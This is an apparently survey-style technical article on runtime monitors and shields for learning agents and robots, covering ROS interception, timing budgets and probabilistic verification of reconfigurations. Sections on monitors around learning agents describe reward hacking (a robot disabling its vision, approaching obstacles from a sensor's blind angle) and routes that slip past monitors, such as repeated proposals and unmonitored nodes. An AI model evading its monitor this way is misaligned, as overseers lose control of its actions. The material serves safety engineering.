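# Runtime verification inside learning agents: checking actions and adaptations against a model, and what the checks cost

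## Learning agents, runtime monitors and the models they check against

Runtime verification techniques check a computer system while it runs by comparing its behaviour with a precise statement of how it should behave. A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses them as it gains experience; it may steer a robot, fly a drone or manage a group of servers. Engineers can attach a runtime monitor to an agent whose mistakes would have serious consequences. The monitor observes the running agent and checks its behaviour against a stated property or model. It often carries an embedded model, a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings, which it uses to calculate the effects of a proposed action or change.

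Runtime checks are still needed after testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine learned software with physical parts, lists open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models among the sources of a gap that remains after all the design-time work. It proposes a layer that enforces safety during operation, using limits and thresholds from the earlier testing and verification.

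### The agent's loop and the self-adaptation loop

An agent repeats a cycle in which sensors deliver an observation, the policy turns it into an action, and motors or other actuators carry the action out. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and in many learning agents it is a neural network. Learning is a second, slower cycle that changes the policy. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the program receives a numerical reward after its actions and adjusts the policy to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. Some agents stop learning before deployment, but others continue in the field, so an engineer's approval of an earlier policy may no longer apply to the current one.

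A monitor that replaces actions also affects what the agent learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, recommends that the agent learn from the action that was executed, not only from the unsafe one it proposed. Otherwise the agent would credit the unsafe action with the safe outcome of its replacement.

Software engineers describe a similar cycle for programs that reconfigure themselves. They divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which watches and adjusts the managed one. The managing system usually follows a design called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, with shared knowledge), which came from IBM in the 2000s, according to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025). In a drone example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), the monitor function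 tracks the drone's state and surroundings, the analyse function detects that the battery is running low and triggers a change, the plan function determines that the drone should abandon its mission and land, and the execute function carries out the plan. The knowledge store typically holds several models of the running system, according to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), and an embedded model fits naturally there. "Monitor" has a narrower meaning in this loop than in "runtime monitor" because it covers only data gathering, while most of the checking happens during analysis and planning.

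An adaptation is a change that the agent makes to itself while running: a new configuration, an edited plan or updated policy weights. DLiSA, the system in *Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems* (2025), makes the simplest kind of adaptation. When the workload changes, for instance because a new job has arrived, it searches within a fixed budget, drawing on configurations it measured under earlier workloads, and installs the best configuration it finds.

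### Actions, adaptations and whole policies

A monitor can check a single action, an adaptation or an entire policy. These checks differ in how often they run, how much they must cover and how long their results stay valid.

An action check takes the current state and one proposed action, and passes or rejects that action before it reaches the actuators. A pass covers only that action, so the check runs at every step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. The software computes the risk of every combination of state and action, and the agent receives a mask that allows only the acceptable actions in its current state.

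An action check does not look inside the policy, so the safety argument for the check can still hold after the policy changes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, present this as a main advantage because engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller that proposes the actions. The claim holds only under certain conditions, which Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose a statistical test passes an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time, and the agent may propose another action after each rejection. If all the candidates are unsafe and the test errs independently on each, the chance that at least one passes within k proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 per cent for ten proposals and 92 per cent for fifty. Repeated proposals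 can therefore get an unsafe action past the test even if the agent is not malicious.

The solution is to certify a set of permitted actions at once and bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this bound is necessary and sufficient for the limit on executing unsafe proposals to hold for every possible policy. To extend the guarantee over a whole run, they also require that the policy has no other route to the actuators and that a separately certified fallback is available. The probability of a violation during the run is then at most the sum of the per-step error bounds, plus the residual risk in the safety argument for the fallback. At 20 commands a second, an error bound of one in a million per step adds up to 7.2 per cent over the 72,000 steps in an hour.

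Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) insist in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that requirements must hold before, during and after an adaptation, and they separate requirements on the managed system from requirements on the process that changes it. A new server configuration may be sound, but switching to it may still lose data or interrupt a transaction. The process also has properties of its own, such as settling time, which is the time between the system detecting the need for a change and reaching the desired state. Checking an adaptation at runtime leaves fewer possibilities to explore than checking it at design time, because many quantities that were unknown during development now have definite values.

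A policy check covers everything the policy would do in every situation the model allows. It is the most informative of the three checks and usually the most demanding. Its result holds only until the policy changes, so an agent that updates its weights needs reverification, a fresh check of the changed policy. A weight update is also an adaptation, and the direct way to check it is to check the resulting policy.

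### Properties and the models behind them

A property is a requirement precise enough for a program to evaluate. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. This is an invariance property, meaning that it must hold at every moment. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, it is written G (distance ≥ 30), where G stands for "always". A probabilistic property sets a threshold on how likely an outcome must be. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. This is written P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal], where F stands for "eventually" and ≤10 limits the number of steps.

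Checking the 30-metre rule only at the present instant is easy but not enough, because an aircraft can be 31 metres from its neighbour and closing too fast to turn away. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car that is two feet from a wall and certain to hit it because it is travelling at 100 miles an hour. To prevent a violation, a monitor needs a model to calculate what follows from the present state.

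For physical motion, the model is often an equation that gives the next state from the current state and the command. Where chance matters, engineers use Markov models. A Markov chain is a set of states linked by transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the probabilities also depend on the action the agent chooses. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. From one cell, it can go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

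Fixing a policy removes the choice of action. If the policy looks only at the current state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and one can calculate the probability of any event of interest. If the robot in that cell always chooses east, it leaves within one attempt with probability 0.6 and within two with probability 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. This policy therefore meets the requirement "leave eastwards within two steps with probability at least 0.8", but would fail it if the limit were one step. The requirement is much stronger when applied to the MDP with no policy fixed, because the standard definition requires it to hold under every policy the agent might follow.

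### Checking before deployment and during operation

Model checking is the classic method for use before deployment. A program checks a property against every behaviour that a formal model allows. The method can handle large models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10 billion states. But the number of states multiplies with every component added, so forty components that are each on or off have about a trillion joint states. The modelled environment also differs from the one the robot meets, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, attempts to narrow that gap often produce models too large to analyse.

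Runtime verification checks a system's current run. A monitor receives events from the system and returns a verdict on whether the run so far satisfies the property. In the strict sense of the term, which *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) follows, runtime verification does not influence the execution. Because it examines only one path, it avoids state explosion but gives no information about the paths the system did not take. The monitor also uses memory, processor time and possibly network bandwidth, which *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) weighs against the benefit of observing the real world.

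*Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that a monitor can check fewer properties than a model checker can. A monitor can check the 30-metre rule because once the distance falls to 29 metres, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Logicians call a run up to such a moment a bad prefix, and they call a property a safety property if every violation has one. "The robot eventually reaches its dock" has no bad prefix, since a robot that has not arrived may still do so. Probability thresholds are also hard to monitor, because the success or failure of one run does not settle whether the chance of success was 0.8. To judge probabilistic properties while the agent runs, a monitor must therefore calculate with an embedded model, which brings some of the computation of model checking, along with the reality gap, into the running system.

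Runtime assurance adds intervention to monitoring. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a human, but a neural network can be supervised in the same way, with a monitor to detect danger and a backup controller or some other means of correcting the command. Researchers use these terms loosely, however. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, lists both runtime monitoring and runtime enforcement among the names for runtime verification.

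### Sound and conservative checks

A check is sound if it never passes anything that violates the property, provided the model is right. Soundness alone is easy to get. A monitor that never let a warehouse robot move would be sound for the property "never drive into a shelf", but the robot would be useless. A check is conservative if it also rejects behaviour that would have been safe, and most of the work in designing monitors goes into making them less conservative while keeping them sound. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield, a monitor that restricts the agent to choices of acceptable risk, admits every policy that is safe in the model and no others. They describe an earlier shield for a related class of models as sound but overly conservative.

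Better algorithms cannot remove all conservatism, because a monitor is limited to the information its sensors provide. Wan and colleagues prove that if two states produce the same sensor readings but require different safe decisions, the probability of certifying an unsafe action and the probability of failing to give a useful permission add up to at least 1. In such a case, a monitor that certifies an unsafe action 1 per cent of the time can guarantee a useful permission no more than 1 per cent of the time.

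The proviso about the model matters just as much. Hobbs and colleagues state that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, the safety guarantees derived from the model are invalid. A proof of soundness applies to the model, so its practical value depends on how well the model matches the real system.

### The control period

A robot's controller issues commands at a fixed rate, and the time between two commands is the control period. Everything has to fit inside it:

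sensing time + policy time + checking time + actuation time ≤ control period

*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) describes a controller for a small robot that follows a painted line. The controller runs on an ordinary processor with no graphics chip and issues 20 commands a second, so it completes its whole monitor–analyse–plan–execute loop within a 50-millisecond control period. In each period it reads a colour image and a depth image, finds the line, looks for obstacles, estimates the robot's movement, chooses between avoiding, following and searching, and sets the wheel speeds. The designers gave up the modularity of a separate managing system because it would have added too much delay.

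They also gave up formal checking in the loop. They write that a probabilistic model checker could in principle verify the recovery procedure, but that constructing the necessary models is too demanding for a real-time control loop. Instead, they tested the procedure in simulation, where the robot found the line again in 103 of 119 induced losses. Other robots have even less time for checks, because control loops of this kind run at 20 to 50 cycles a second, which leaves only 20 milliseconds per cycle at the fastest rate.

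Suppose perception takes 35 of the 50 milliseconds, and the policy and the motor command together take 5. That leaves 10 milliseconds for a check, which must meet that limit every time. If one check in a thousand overruns, a robot at 20 commands a second will miss a deadline about every 50 seconds. A computation that needs longer has to move out of the loop. Engineers can run it in advance and store the answers, or run it alongside the loop while the old configuration stays in force. Anything left in the loop, even looking up a stored answer, counts towards the 50 milliseconds.

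## How a monitor intercepts an agent's actions

A monitor can stop a command only if the command passes through a point the monitor controls. Many robots have such a point because their software runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a platform on which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. A node can publish messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. A node can also call a service, which takes a request and returns a response. For jobs that take time, such as driving to another room, ROS 2 (the current version) provides actions. A ROS action begins with a request that states a goal, and the node responsible for the job accepts or rejects it.

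### One command, step by step

ROSMonitoring, an open-source framework, puts a monitor between nodes by changing channel names in the robot's start-up files. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) extended it to ROS actions in *ROSMonitoring in Action* and tried it on a simulated robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. Separate programs control the driving and the arm, and neither has full information about the other. One rule forbids new requests to open the gripper while the robot is driving. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box it was carrying.

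Suppose that a learned policy on this robot chooses to open the gripper halfway through a drive.

1. The policy's node sends a request to open the gripper. Because of the changed names, the request goes to the monitor instead of the gripper's controller.
2. The monitor converts the request into a text record and adds the kind of event, the name of the ROS action and the identifier of the goal.
3. The monitor sends this record to the oracle, a separate program that does the checking. The oracle turns the raw data into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. Here "gripper-opening request" is true. "Navigation active" is also true, because the driving software accepted a goal earlier and has not yet reported that it ended.
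4. The oracle evaluates the rule G (gripper-opening request → not navigation active), which is false for this event, and returns a verdict of "violated".
5. The monitor sends the policy's node a valid reply saying that the controller has not accepted the goal. The controller never receives the request, and the robot drives on with the box.

If the robot had been standing still, the monitor would have forwarded the request and then sent the oracle the controller's reply for a second check.

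The monitor has to block a command in a way that suits the protocol. If it drops a request, the policy's node keeps waiting for an answer. Once a controller has accepted a goal, blocking messages such as progress reports doesn't stop the robot, so the monitor has to send a cancellation. For a continuous stream of velocity commands, it is simpler to replace the command. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this on a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. A small node forwards each velocity command unchanged unless a separate safety program has requested a stop, in which case it sends a command of zero velocity instead.

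Errors can enter at step 3 even if the rule is right. Another rule for the simulated robot allows driving only when the arm is in one of two compact positions, and the oracle works out the position from the joint angles. If an engineer sets the tolerance on those angles too wide, the oracle will evaluate the rule correctly but still let the robot drive with its arm extended.

### A property as an automaton

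Rules about the order of events are easier to check with an automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. In temporal logic, the rule "after a low-battery signal, no new task until docked" is G (low battery → (no new task W docked)). The operator W, or "weak until", means that no new task may start before the robot docks, but the robot need not ever dock.

The automaton has three states. In Free, the robot may start tasks, and a low-battery signal moves the automaton to Restricted. In Restricted, docking returns it to Free, and starting a new task moves it to Error, which it cannot leave. All other events do not change the state. A monitor that blocks commands handles five events as follows.

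| Event | State before | Response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New task | Free | Release | Free |
| 2. Low battery | Free | None needed | Restricted |
| 3. New task | Restricted | Block | Restricted |
| 4. Docked | Restricted | None needed | Free |
| 5. New task | Free | Release | Free |

A monitor that only observed would enter Error at the third event and stay there, because the violation would already have happened. The blocking monitor computes the transition before the command runs, finds that it leads to Error, and withholds the command. It stays in Restricted because the task never started. The fifth event exposes a weakness in the rule, which restricts the robot only until it docks rather than until it has charged. The robot may therefore take a new task as soon as it docks, with its battery still almost empty.

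The run in the table never proves the rule true, because a later low-battery signal could still lead to a violation. Monitors therefore need a third verdict, "unknown", beside "true" and "false". Some property languages split "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The monitor in that paper blocks a service request on either "false" or "presumably false". A rule such as "every low-battery signal leads to docking" is presumably false from the signal until the robot docks, so a monitor that enforced it with this blocking policy could block the request to dock.

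The monitor also needs a clock to check deadlines, because an event that fails to arrive cannot trigger a transition. The monitor in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) starts a timer when the automaton enters a state with a deadline, and treats the timer's expiry as an event. Checking an automaton takes little computation because the monitor stores only the current state and compares each new event with the transitions that leave it. On an Arduino board with a 16 MHz processor, this monitor took 0.13 milliseconds per event for an automaton with 5 states and 25 transitions.

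### Inside the agent's process or outside it

An engineer can build the check into the agent's own program, for example as a function call before every motor command. In *GRuM*, Vierhauser, Garmendia and colleagues (2023) mention several ways to collect data from a running system, including calls added to the source code, changes to the compiled byte code and a dedicated data bus. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) explains that embedded monitor code runs on the same thread as the component it checks. Such code adds little delay because it doesn't need to exchange messages with the agent, and it can read internal values that the agent never publishes. But if the agent's program hangs or crashes, the check stops too, and a memory error in the agent can corrupt the monitor.

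A separate monitor keeps running if the agent's program crashes, but every event has to be converted and sent to it. On ROS, a separate monitor also lets engineers check software without editing it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando enforced their rules without changing the driving software, the arm planner or the controllers. Rule checks can intercept a software agent's actions at the same point, by examining a language model's tool calls before they run.

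A message-based monitor sees only messages, so it cannot intercept motor currents that a policy writes straight to the hardware. In ROSMonitoring, coverage also depends on a configuration file in which engineers list the nodes whose requests should go through the monitor. A node they forget to list can still reach the controller directly, which would break Wan and colleagues' condition that the policy has no route to the actuators except through the monitor.

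Engineers also have to update the monitor as the rest of the system changes. Vierhauser and colleagues give the example of a drone that gains the ability to take water samples. Light reflected from the water could cause dangerous changes in altitude, so the monitor needs a new check. Their tool, GRuM, generates the data-collecting code and the monitoring platform from a model of the parts worth monitoring, and engineers regenerate both when the system changes. A common flight controller has over 1,200 settings and sensor values, but engineers usually monitor only a few of them in flight, so the model can stay small.

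### Waiting for the verdict or checking in parallel

A blocking monitor holds a command until the verdict arrives, while a parallel monitor lets the command through and checks it afterwards. Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017) treat the two as ends of a spectrum in *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*. Near the blocking end, the method in *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) halts only the component that produced the event, so the others can continue. ROSMonitoring's filtering mode is similar, except that all the channels of one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, so two unrelated commands may delay each other.

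Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much time blocking adds on a desktop computer, using ROS actions that only computed short number sequences and an oracle that approved everything. The results therefore include the time for interception and messaging but hardly any for checking. In the median test, the work took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. The median extra time per action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for the shortest sequences to 16.80 milliseconds for the longest, which produced more and larger messages.

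The ratio would be far smaller for a drive that lasts a minute, and the authors warn against applying it to longer robot actions. The absolute times are more useful. Each action goes through at least four checks in a row, so a single check on the shortest sequences added less than 1.5 milliseconds on average. That would fit into the 10 milliseconds left for checking in the earlier example with a 50-millisecond control period. But designing a control loop requires the worst-case time, and the benchmark gives medians from a processor much faster than those in many robots. The benchmark also ran one action at a time, so it did not test how much simultaneous commands delay each other.

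A parallel monitor avoids this delay. *RTAMT* (2025) describes one that runs as a ROS node, subscribes to the topics named in a property and publishes a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the property. However, a parallel monitor may detect a violation late (*On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, 2015), after the command that caused it has already reached the motors.

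Parallel monitoring also uses network capacity. In the usual ROS 2 set-up, the publisher sends a separate copy of each message to every subscriber, so a subscribing monitor adds traffic equal to the message size times the publishing rate. The test workloads in *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) include a laser scanner's point cloud of 2.72 megabytes, sent 20 times a second. One copy takes about 435 megabits per second, and a second copy for a monitor on another computer would nearly fill a one-gigabit link. In one test where the link saturated, a standard observation tool caused the robot's real subscriber to lose 38.5 per cent of its messages. Velocity commands are much smaller, so the problem arises mainly with monitors that read raw sensor data.

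Yu and colleagues avoid the extra copy by capturing packets from the network as they pass, although this passive capture cannot block anything. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, their tool used 7.3 per cent of the processor to measure the rate of a heavy message stream, while the standard tool used 42 per cent.

Safe-ROS combines the two approaches. The safety program examines laser-scanner data in parallel with the driving software, and velocity commands pass through only a small node that forwards or replaces them. The robot does not have to wait for the slower check, but the stop signal can come too late. The safety program requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so sensing, checking, messaging and braking would all have to finish within that time.

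Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to verify that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The model checker could not express time limits, so this check would pass even if the robot stopped only after a collision. The researchers therefore relied on laboratory tests for evidence on timing. They moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped each time.

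### Monitors around a learning agent

*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) proposed WiseML, an approach that puts such a monitor around a reinforcement-learning agent. The paper presented it as a vision, without an implementation or experiments. In its driving example, the agent earns rewards for staying in the middle of the lane and keeping to the desired speed. The monitor enforces invariants, such as keeping a distance from other vehicles and staying on the road.

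Before each action takes effect, the monitor predicts its result on an abstract model that it updates from the sensors. If the predicted result would violate an invariant, the monitor blocks the action and sends feedback that changes the agent's reward, so the agent learns to avoid similar actions. According to Carwehl and colleagues, Mallozzi and others later built such monitors by hand.

The 2018 paper already identified the main difficulty with prediction. A thorough check can take so long that its answer is out of date. For example, the traffic light may turn red while the monitor calculates whether the car can cross a junction within two seconds. A quicker check might miss something, such as the size of the object a pedestrian is carrying.

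Feeding verdicts back into the reward creates another problem, because the agent learns to avoid alarms, which it can sometimes do without avoiding violations. Mallozzi and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess and learns to switch off its vision. An agent that loses reward for every alarm could similarly learn to approach obstacles from an angle that the monitor's sensor does not cover. This requires no intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward.

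The learning component should not be able to change the monitor's rules, state, inputs or verdicts. Running the monitor in a separate process protects its memory. Running it on a separate computer also prevents a burst of training or image processing from delaying the check. A separate sensor helps when the agent's own sensor fails. Some designs build the monitor in hardware.

Each of these measures adds cost, and prototypes often leave some out. In Safe-ROS, the safety program is written in a different language from the driving software and runs outside ROS, but it shares the robot's computer and laser scanner. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that full separation is still a goal. A scanner fault could both make the robot drive towards an obstacle and prevent the safety program from detecting it.

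### When the monitor crashes or its inputs are late

If a blocking monitor crashes, commands stop reaching the motors. A motor controller that holds the last velocity until it receives a new one will then keep the robot moving, so the controller needs its own time limit, after which it stops the robot.

Safe-ROS has the opposite weakness, because its forwarding node lets every command through if the safety program crashes before requesting a stop. Benjumea and colleagues modelled the node in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They proved that the node sends only zero velocity when the safety program has requested a stop, and that it otherwise forwards commands unchanged, including after such a crash. The usual remedy is for the safety program to send a regular "all clear" signal and for the node to stop the robot if the signal doesn't arrive.

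The safety system in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) brings a humanoid robot to a standstill when communication fails. The robot has to halt in a balanced standing position, because it could fall if the system cut the power. The software that receives the stop command runs on the robot's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating. That software uses the robot's own locomotion policy to perform the halt, so the emergency stop depends on the policy it is supposed to restrain.

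Late inputs can produce wrong verdicts even when every component is working. Messages on one ROS topic normally arrive in the order the publisher sent them, but messages on different topics may not. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested this on the battery system of a firefighting drone, using the older ROS 1. One node published the charge level, and another published whether that level was healthy, low or critical. This status often reached the monitor before the charge level it was based on, and the monitor reported false violations in every run.

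They corrected this by having the monitor sort messages by publication time, which made all the verdicts correct. To be sure of the order, however, the monitor releases nothing until it holds at least one message from every channel, so a rarely used channel delays all the others. In the test, messages piled up until the charge fell to 40 per cent and triggered a call to the drone's light panel. Sorting can also cause a deadlock, in which the monitor holds back a message while waiting for another that the robot cannot send until it receives the first. The 2024 version had no time limit to break such a deadlock. For a fast control loop, a better rule is to stop the robot, or hand over to a backup controller, when an input exceeds a set age.

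A parallel monitor with its own copy of the data can check a different sequence of messages from the one the robot acted on, because the two can lose different messages. Yu and colleagues randomly dropped 10 per cent of messages on a link and compared what a standard recording tool missed with what the real subscriber missed. Both missed similar numbers of messages, but only 9 per cent of those the subscriber missed were also missing from the recording.

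### Changing the property during operation

The rules may need to change while the agent is running. Carwehl and colleagues studied this with a body sensor network, a set of medical sensors that report to a central hub. Their rule required the thermometer to reply within two seconds of the hub's request for data, followed by the pulse sensor. Suppose the medical staff add a glucose sensor after the thermometer has replied. If an engineer installs a new monitor, it starts from its initial state and waits for the next measuring cycle, so the current cycle goes unchecked.

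Their solution is to edit the automaton and keep its current state. Events from the sensors wait in a queue, and the monitor processes them one at a time. To change the rule, the software puts an adaptation event in the same queue. When the monitor reaches that event, it edits the automaton instead of performing a check. In the example, it adds a state in which the hub waits for the glucose reading. The monitor checks events queued before the change against the old rule and later events against the new one, and it cannot edit the automaton in the middle of a check. If an edit removes the state the monitor is in, the monitor moves to the next state in the chain.

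On the Arduino, editing the automaton took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 milliseconds to delete it and install a new one. Each figure comes from ten runs of 3,000 changes. Editing also keeps the record of which sensors have replied, which matters more than the 4 milliseconds saved because a restart can leave a whole cycle unchecked.

The evidence for correctness is weaker when the rules change. With fixed rules, the monitor classified all 180 test runs correctly. For changed rules, the researchers had no reference answers, so they could only demonstrate the method on a single requirement that changed in five ways. A person also has to decide what the new rule should be, which slows the process but prevents a learning agent from relaxing its own limits. The automata do not handle probabilistic properties, such as a limit on how often a sensor may fail to reply, and Carwehl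 and colleagues left those for future work.

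## Checking a reconfiguration against a probabilistic model

A monitor has to calculate with probabilities to check a limit on how often a sensor may fail to reply. Runtime quantitative verification applies this kind of calculation to adaptations. The agent keeps a Markov model of itself and its surroundings in which some transition probabilities are variables, and monitoring supplies their current values. When the values change, a verifier computes whether the present configuration still meets its requirements. If it doesn't, the verifier tests other configurations on the model before the agent adopts one.

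Agents change their configuration far less often than they issue commands, so this check can usually run outside the control loop. It has more time to finish than a check on a command, but it requires a much larger calculation. One underwater vehicle discussed below reconsiders its configuration every 5 seconds, 100 times the 50-millisecond control period of the line-following robot.

### Repeating the proof while the system runs

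Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, start with an engineer proving before release that a specification S, together with assumptions D about the outside world, implies the requirements R. If the assumptions are wrong from the beginning or become false later, the proof doesn't apply to the running system. Developers traditionally withdraw the software, change it, test it again and redeploy it, which is too slow for a system that must run continuously. Calinescu and colleagues therefore propose keeping S, D and R inside the running system, updating D from observations, and repeating the proof each time D changes.

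Their example is a medical-assistance system built from services that outside companies provide. One service analyses a patient's data. Depending on the result, the system changes the patient's drugs, raises an alarm or does nothing. A requirement limits the probability that a call to the analysis service leads to a failed alarm to 0.005. In the model, 12 per cent of successful analyses call for an alarm, so this probability is

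(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

where x is the failure rate of the alarm service and y is that of the analysis service. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, the result is 0.0048 and the requirement holds. If monitoring raises the estimate of x to 0.05, the result becomes 0.0060 and the requirement fails. The planning step then tests other alarm providers on the model and selects one that restores all the requirements.

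Patients can also request an alarm. If all the failures that raised x came from such requests, then no analysis has yet led to a failed alarm, but the calculation already shows that the risk is too high. A monitor that examines only the current run could not give this warning.

Calinescu and colleagues write that the method provides "irrefutable proof" that the chosen reconfiguration is correct, but the proof covers only the model. The value of x is estimated from data, and in the Markov chain each alarm call has the same chance of failure regardless of whether the previous one failed. If a network outage makes ten calls fail in a row, the formula will understate the danger during the outage and may overstate it afterwards.

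### From transition probabilities to a verdict

The general calculation is easiest to follow on a small model with four states. An agent sends a message, which arrives with probability p. After a failure, the agent tries again with probability r and otherwise gives up.

| From | To Sending | To Failed | To Delivered | To Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| Failed | r | 0 | 0 | 1 − r |

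Delivered and Abandoned are absorbing states, which the process never leaves. Sending and Failed are transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. The matrix Q (the two left-hand columns of numbers) contains the probabilities of moving between transient states, and the matrix R (the two right-hand columns) contains the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. R here is not the set of requirements.

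The entries of Q², Q³ and so on give the probability of being in each transient state after two steps, three steps and so on. Adding them all up, together with the identity matrix I for step zero, gives the expected number of visits to each transient state:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Multiplying by R gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state:

B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

For the message, the first row of (I − Q)⁻¹ is 1 and 1 − p, both divided by 1 − (1 − p)r. Multiplying that row by the Delivered column of R gives

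P(success) = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

The first entry of the same row, 1 / (1 − (1 − p)r), is the expected number of sends per message, so one matrix inversion gives both this number and the reliability.

Suppose the requirement is that at least 97 per cent of messages arrive. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the probability of success is 0.978 and the configuration passes. The agent then moves behind a wall, and monitoring lowers the estimate of p to 0.85. The probability of success falls to 0.966, so the configuration fails. The agent can change r but not p, so the verifier computes the probability of success for several values of r.

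| Retry probability r | P(success) at p = 0.85 | Expected sends | Meets 0.97? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.966 | 1.14 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.974 | 1.15 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.983 | 1.16 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.991 | 1.17 | Yes |

Three candidates pass, so the agent needs another criterion to choose among them. If the priority is saving battery, it will choose r = 0.85, but then the requirement fails again once p drops below 0.83. With r = 0.95, the requirement holds until p drops below 0.62, for only 0.02 more sends per message. An agent that always adopts the passing configuration that uses the least energy may soon have to search again.

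### Why an ordinary model checker struggles

A model with two transient states can be solved by hand, but a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) models one sensor on an underwater vehicle with 5 states, so three sensors have 125 joint states, six have 15,625 and ten have almost 10 million. The thesis also mentions a model with 176 trillion states for a simple cloud service that has four servers, two copies of a web application and two databases.

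The number of operations needed to solve the equations directly grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states makes the work about eight times larger. The verifier also has to repeat this work for each candidate configuration. Six sensors that can each be on or off give 64 combinations. If the vehicle can also travel at 40 different speeds, there are 2,560 candidates, and the verifier must check every requirement on each of them.

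Filieri and Tamburrelli (2013), in *Probabilistic Verification at Runtime for Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that traditional model checkers can hardly meet the time and memory limits of a running system. Calinescu and colleagues largely accept this. They had used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to manage power, data-centre resources and web services. They found the overhead acceptable for small and medium-sized systems but called for faster algorithms for larger ones.

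An ordinary model checker isn't an option on the smallest devices. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi's *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* describes a sensor node with an 8 MHz processor, 10 kilobytes of working memory and 48 kilobytes of flash. Even if a model checker could fit, running it regularly would use up the energy that the adaptation was supposed to save.

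### Formulas computed in advance

The expression p / (1 − (1 − p)r) suggests a way around the problem. Deriving it required inverting a matrix, but the agent only needs to insert the current values of p and r. Filieri and colleagues automate this approach in a tool called WM. Before deployment, WM takes a property and a Markov chain with variables, and produces a formula. At runtime, the agent evaluates the formula and compares the result with the threshold.

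The two main ways to derive the formula are state elimination and algebraic methods. State elimination removes states one at a time and reconnects their neighbours. In the message example, removing Failed gives Sending a loop back to itself with probability (1 − p)r. Removing that loop means dividing the probabilities of Sending's other transitions by 1 − (1 − p)r. Algebraic methods, which WM uses, solve the matrix equations with symbols in place of numbers.

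Filieri and colleagues applied WM to a radio protocol for sensor networks. A host node distributes a communication schedule once every T milliseconds. A long period saves energy in normal operation, but a node that has lost contact must keep its radio on for longer while it waits to rejoin. If a node receives each schedule with probability p, its expected radio time while rejoining, in milliseconds, is

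(T − 855p + 1035p² − 1000p³) / p³

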